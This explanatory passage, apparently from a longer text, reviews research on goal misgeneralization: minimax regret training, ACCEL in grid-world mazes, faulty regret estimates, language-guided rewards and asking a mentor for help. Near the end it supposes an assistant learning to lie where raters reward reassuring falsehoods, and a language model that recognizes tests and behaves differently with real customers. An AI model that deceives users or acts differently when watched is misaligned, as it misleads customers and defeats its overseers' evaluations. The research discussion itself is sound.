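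*Minimax expected regret* builds this search into training. A second algorithm, the adversary, picks the mix of levels Λ on which the agent's policy π has the highest average regret G. The agent trains to make that worst case as small as possible:

minimize over π the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels, so a failure in a rare level lowers that average only slightly. An adversary that chooses the levels can pick the rare one every time.

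An adversary that looks for levels with a low return can fill its collection with mazes where walls cut off the cheese. An agent can learn nothing in these mazes, and their regret is zero because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this kind of adversary, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of its collection in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. Agents trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

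### The guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization (Theorem 2). If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return in deployment is within ε of the best achievable, however common distinguishing levels become. The proof has three steps:

1. The deployment mix is one of the mixes the adversary could have picked, so the policy's regret in deployment cannot exceed its worst-case regret.
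2. The agent can see the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally in every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and the trained policy's is at most ε.
3. Regret is the shortfall from the best return, so the policy falls at most ε short in deployment.

The proxy-seeking policy from the earlier example passed ordinary training because levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal were so rare. An adversary would pick only those levels, and the policy would fail by a wide margin. With the same tolerance of 0.01, a policy that passed the adversary's test would lose at most 0.01 in deployment, compared with more than 0.72 after ordinary training.

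An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only from ε to ε + η, provided the regret it finds is always within η of the true maximum. The proof requires no assumption about which rules a network tends to learn first.

Whether minimax regret training exposes a wrong goal depends on the agent seeing everything relevant. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two equally likely doors, and the mouse can open only one. Even the best policy has an average regret of 0.5 on those levels. Minimax regret does not push the agent to reduce its regret below 0.5 on any other level, so a mouse that often ignores cheese in plain sight could still satisfy the rule. An assistant that cannot tell whether a customer is lying presents a similar problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refined rule that keeps reducing regret in the other levels.

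### Three grid worlds

The experiments used small mazes in which a mouse moves one square at a time:

| World | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
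| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training, called domain randomization, drew levels from a fixed mix. The two adversarial methods kept a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on those. Prioritized level replay could add only levels drawn from the original mix. ACCEL also made small random edits to levels in the collection, such as moving a wall, so one distinguishing level could produce many similar ones. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

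With the cheese in the corner, both adversarial methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact maximum return for each level. It then worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. The agents that failed elsewhere had learned the wrong goal, since they still did well in ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones.

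Training for longer is a poor substitute for adversarial methods. In the dish world, ordinary training with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually corrected the goal after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps did less than most of the adversarial methods did in 200 million. In the two cheese worlds, adversarial runs took about twice as long as ordinary ones, because the adversarial methods also have to play levels just to estimate regret.

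The 1% and 10% thresholds depend on details of the setup. In the dish world, the agent's input showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers reduced the dish to one layer, even ordinary training became fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels.

If the original mix contains no levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, an adversary that only selects or lightly edits levels won't find any. ACCEL solved this when the researchers let its edits move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests. But someone had to decide that those things could vary, and a level generator that never moved the cheese could not have revealed that the mouse was ignoring it.

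### When the estimate of regret is wrong

Outside simple mazes, nobody can compute the best achievable return exactly, so the researchers estimated how far the agent fell short of it by subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it had ever earned there. The estimate worked reasonably well in the two cheese worlds but failed in keys and chests, where ACCEL with it did worse than ordinary training.

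In an invented example, an adversary picks training levels by estimated regret, which is the agent's highest return so far minus its average return. One level has ten keys and three chests, and the best route earns 2.8. The agent always collects needless keys first, averages 2.0 and has never earned more than 2.1. Its true regret is 0.8, but the estimate is 0.1. In an ordinary level with many chests, the agent averages 2.1 and once earned 2.6 on a lucky run, so the estimate is 0.5. The adversary therefore picks the ordinary level, and the agent keeps collecting needless keys.

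The estimate is reliable only if the agent has sometimes done well by chance, which was unlikely with so few chests. ACCEL's greater freedom seems to have made the problem worse, because ACCEL produced more of whatever levels scored highly on the faulty estimate. The same problem could arise with values. If an assistant has never volunteered that a customer is owed money, its past scores don't show that a better answer was possible.

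### Telling the agent what matters

Other remedies give the agent information about the goal that its training rewards left out, such as a written description of the task. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used a language model in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* to turn such descriptions into filters that hide irrelevant features from a simulated robot, which then learned by copying a few demonstrations. The filters resembled ones that people had designed, and the robot coped better with spurious correlations and ambiguous instructions.

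*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) similarly uses language to infer a reward from demonstrations. A demonstration shows how to do a task but not which details matter. A language model therefore uses the instruction to identify the irrelevant details, and training makes the inferred reward insensitive to them. If the instruction is ambiguous, the language model uses the demonstrations to clarify it.

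This is close to an invariance method in which the language model selects the features to ignore. It works best when the instruction makes clear which features matter, as "bring me the cup" does for a robot that might otherwise attend to the colour of the table. "Treat customers fairly" leaves much more open to interpretation. Stating some goals may also leave others ambiguous. Dorn et al. (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where only some of the goals could be stated explicitly. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no apparent reason.

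A language model can also judge the agent's behaviour. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, paused the training of a maze-running mouse two-thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 examples of its runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the runs didn't reveal whether the mouse was seeking the cheese or its location. It suggested moving the cheese, so the researchers ran the mouse in mazes with randomly placed cheese and had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for the rest of training, in the original mazes.

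The mouse then found misplaced cheese more often in seven of the settings tested, which differed in how far the cheese could be from the corner during training. It did no better when the cheese never left the corner. A better reward model could have little effect there, because going to the corner and going to the cheese were the same behaviour in every training maze. GPT-4 supplied a missing judgement, but the agent still needed to train in situations where that judgement made a difference.

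### Asking for help

If developers cannot anticipate a situation, perhaps the agent can recognize it as unfamiliar and ask what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, then let it ask for help from a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. The first agent asked whenever its choice of action was unusually uncertain.

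Asking for help always improved the results, but the timing was poor. The agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. A detector for unusual observations did better, but no better than asking at random moments, which brought in some help early.

To find out why, the researchers trained a controller on the test levels to decide when to ask. A controller that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it was not. One that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often when a coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and seemed to ask mainly near ledges. The agent had apparently not learned to represent the coin at all, so its internal state could not indicate that the coin was in the wrong place.

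This obstacle may be smaller for language models, which represent much moral content before any value training. But a model can represent a consideration and still be confident in the wrong answer, and so have no more reason to ask the expert than the CoinRun agent had. The experiment also ignored the cost of the expert's time, which would matter to a company whose assistant handles thousands of cases a day.

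### Keeping more than one goal in mind

Instead of settling on one goal, an agent can keep several that fit its training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied a proprietary algorithm to images from 50 levels with misplaced coins, without any reward. It produced two hypotheses about what the original reward had been for, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. The researchers then tested four agents on 50,000 new levels:

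| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Pursues the hypothesis a person picked | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent collected barely more coins than one that just moved right. The largest gain came from asking a person to choose once between two images. The best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the test covered only one game with two obvious candidate goals.

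In CoinRun, pursuing both candidate goals is a sensible precaution because an agent can get the coin and then go on to the end. But someone has to choose when the goals conflict, as they do for an assistant that cannot both tell a customer about an error and conceal it. That choice is easy only if people agree on the answer.

Corrective situations may also do more good early in training, before a proxy that still earns reward becomes established. Brown and Young found that when an agent's second training target shared a feature with its first, the agent strengthened its preference for the shared feature and learned to value the new feature much less. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings might keep seeking red things and have little preference for rings. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts such preferences from an agent's training history. It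 could help developers spot likely proxies in advance, although so far it has covered only colours and shapes in mazes.

### Invariance methods for agents

Researchers have also extended invariance methods from prediction to action. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (2020) looks for a representation of the agent's observations for which the same policy is best in every training domain. It treats training as a game in which each player adjusts the policy for one domain, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) applies the work of Peters and Arjovsky to reinforcement learning. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) applies invariant risk minimization to agents that copy an expert, replacing prediction error with a measure of how badly the agent imitates the expert.

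All three papers aim at good performance in new domains, and a performance score alone does not distinguish a wrong goal from a missing skill. The two methods from 2020 also predate the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained agents. The papers are therefore not evidence that invariance keeps agents from pursuing the wrong goal.

There is also reason to doubt that invariance methods would help much in a game like CoinRun. If the coin is at the end of every level in every domain, "go to the end" is as stable as "get the coin", and no invariance method can separate them. If the coin is at the end of 95% of levels in one domain and 70% in another, going to the end earns reward at a different rate in each, so a method could detect the proxy. But 5% and 30% of the levels in those domains distinguish the two goals, and placing the coin randomly in only 2% of levels was enough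 to make the failure rare under ordinary training. Invariance methods would be most useful when far fewer levels distinguish the goals, but the difference between domains is then also harder to detect.

### Who scores the distinguishing situations?

Minimax regret is supported by a proof and by direct measurements of goal misgeneralization, but both depend on the reward being correct in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. The assumption is harmless in a maze, because the program that awards the point has access to the cheese's location. For a value such as fairness, people often disagree about the correct score in unusual cases.

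If the assumption fails, minimax regret can do more harm than ordinary training. Suppose raters score an assistant correctly in 99% of situations, but in the other 1% they give a reassuring falsehood 0.9 and the truth 0.6. An assistant that always tells the truth, and is otherwise perfect, loses 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 on average, so it passes ordinary training with a tolerance of 0.01. An adversary would concentrate on the 1%, where the honest assistant has a measured regret of 0.3 and fails. The theorem still holds, but it now guarantees a high score from the raters, which the assistant can get only by lying in those situations.

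A developer could use the adversary more cautiously by carefully reviewing the situations it finds before training on them. High measured regret means that the assistant and the reward signal disagree, and a reviewer could decide which is wrong. This would protect the honest assistant in the example. It would not reveal a mistake that the assistant and the raters share, such as treating politeness as fairness, because the measured regret would be zero.

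The method is more promising for the parts of a value that a script can check, such as whether the assistant told the customer the correct refund. An adversary could generate thousands of cases in which hiding a refund would close the ticket sooner, and the script would still score the assistant correctly in even the most tempting ones.

The guarantee also holds only if the adversary's search includes the situations the agent will meet. The mouse meets only simulated mazes, which the adversary can generate. A language model may recognize an invented scenario as a test and behave differently with customers, so low regret across every such scenario would not guarantee low regret in real use.

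Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax regret to improve as AI does, because more capable systems would make more capable adversaries. This is reasonable for finding revealing situations and estimating how well an agent could have done in them. But a better adversary would also be better at finding the reward's mistakes, so the reward would have to become more reliable as the adversary improved.
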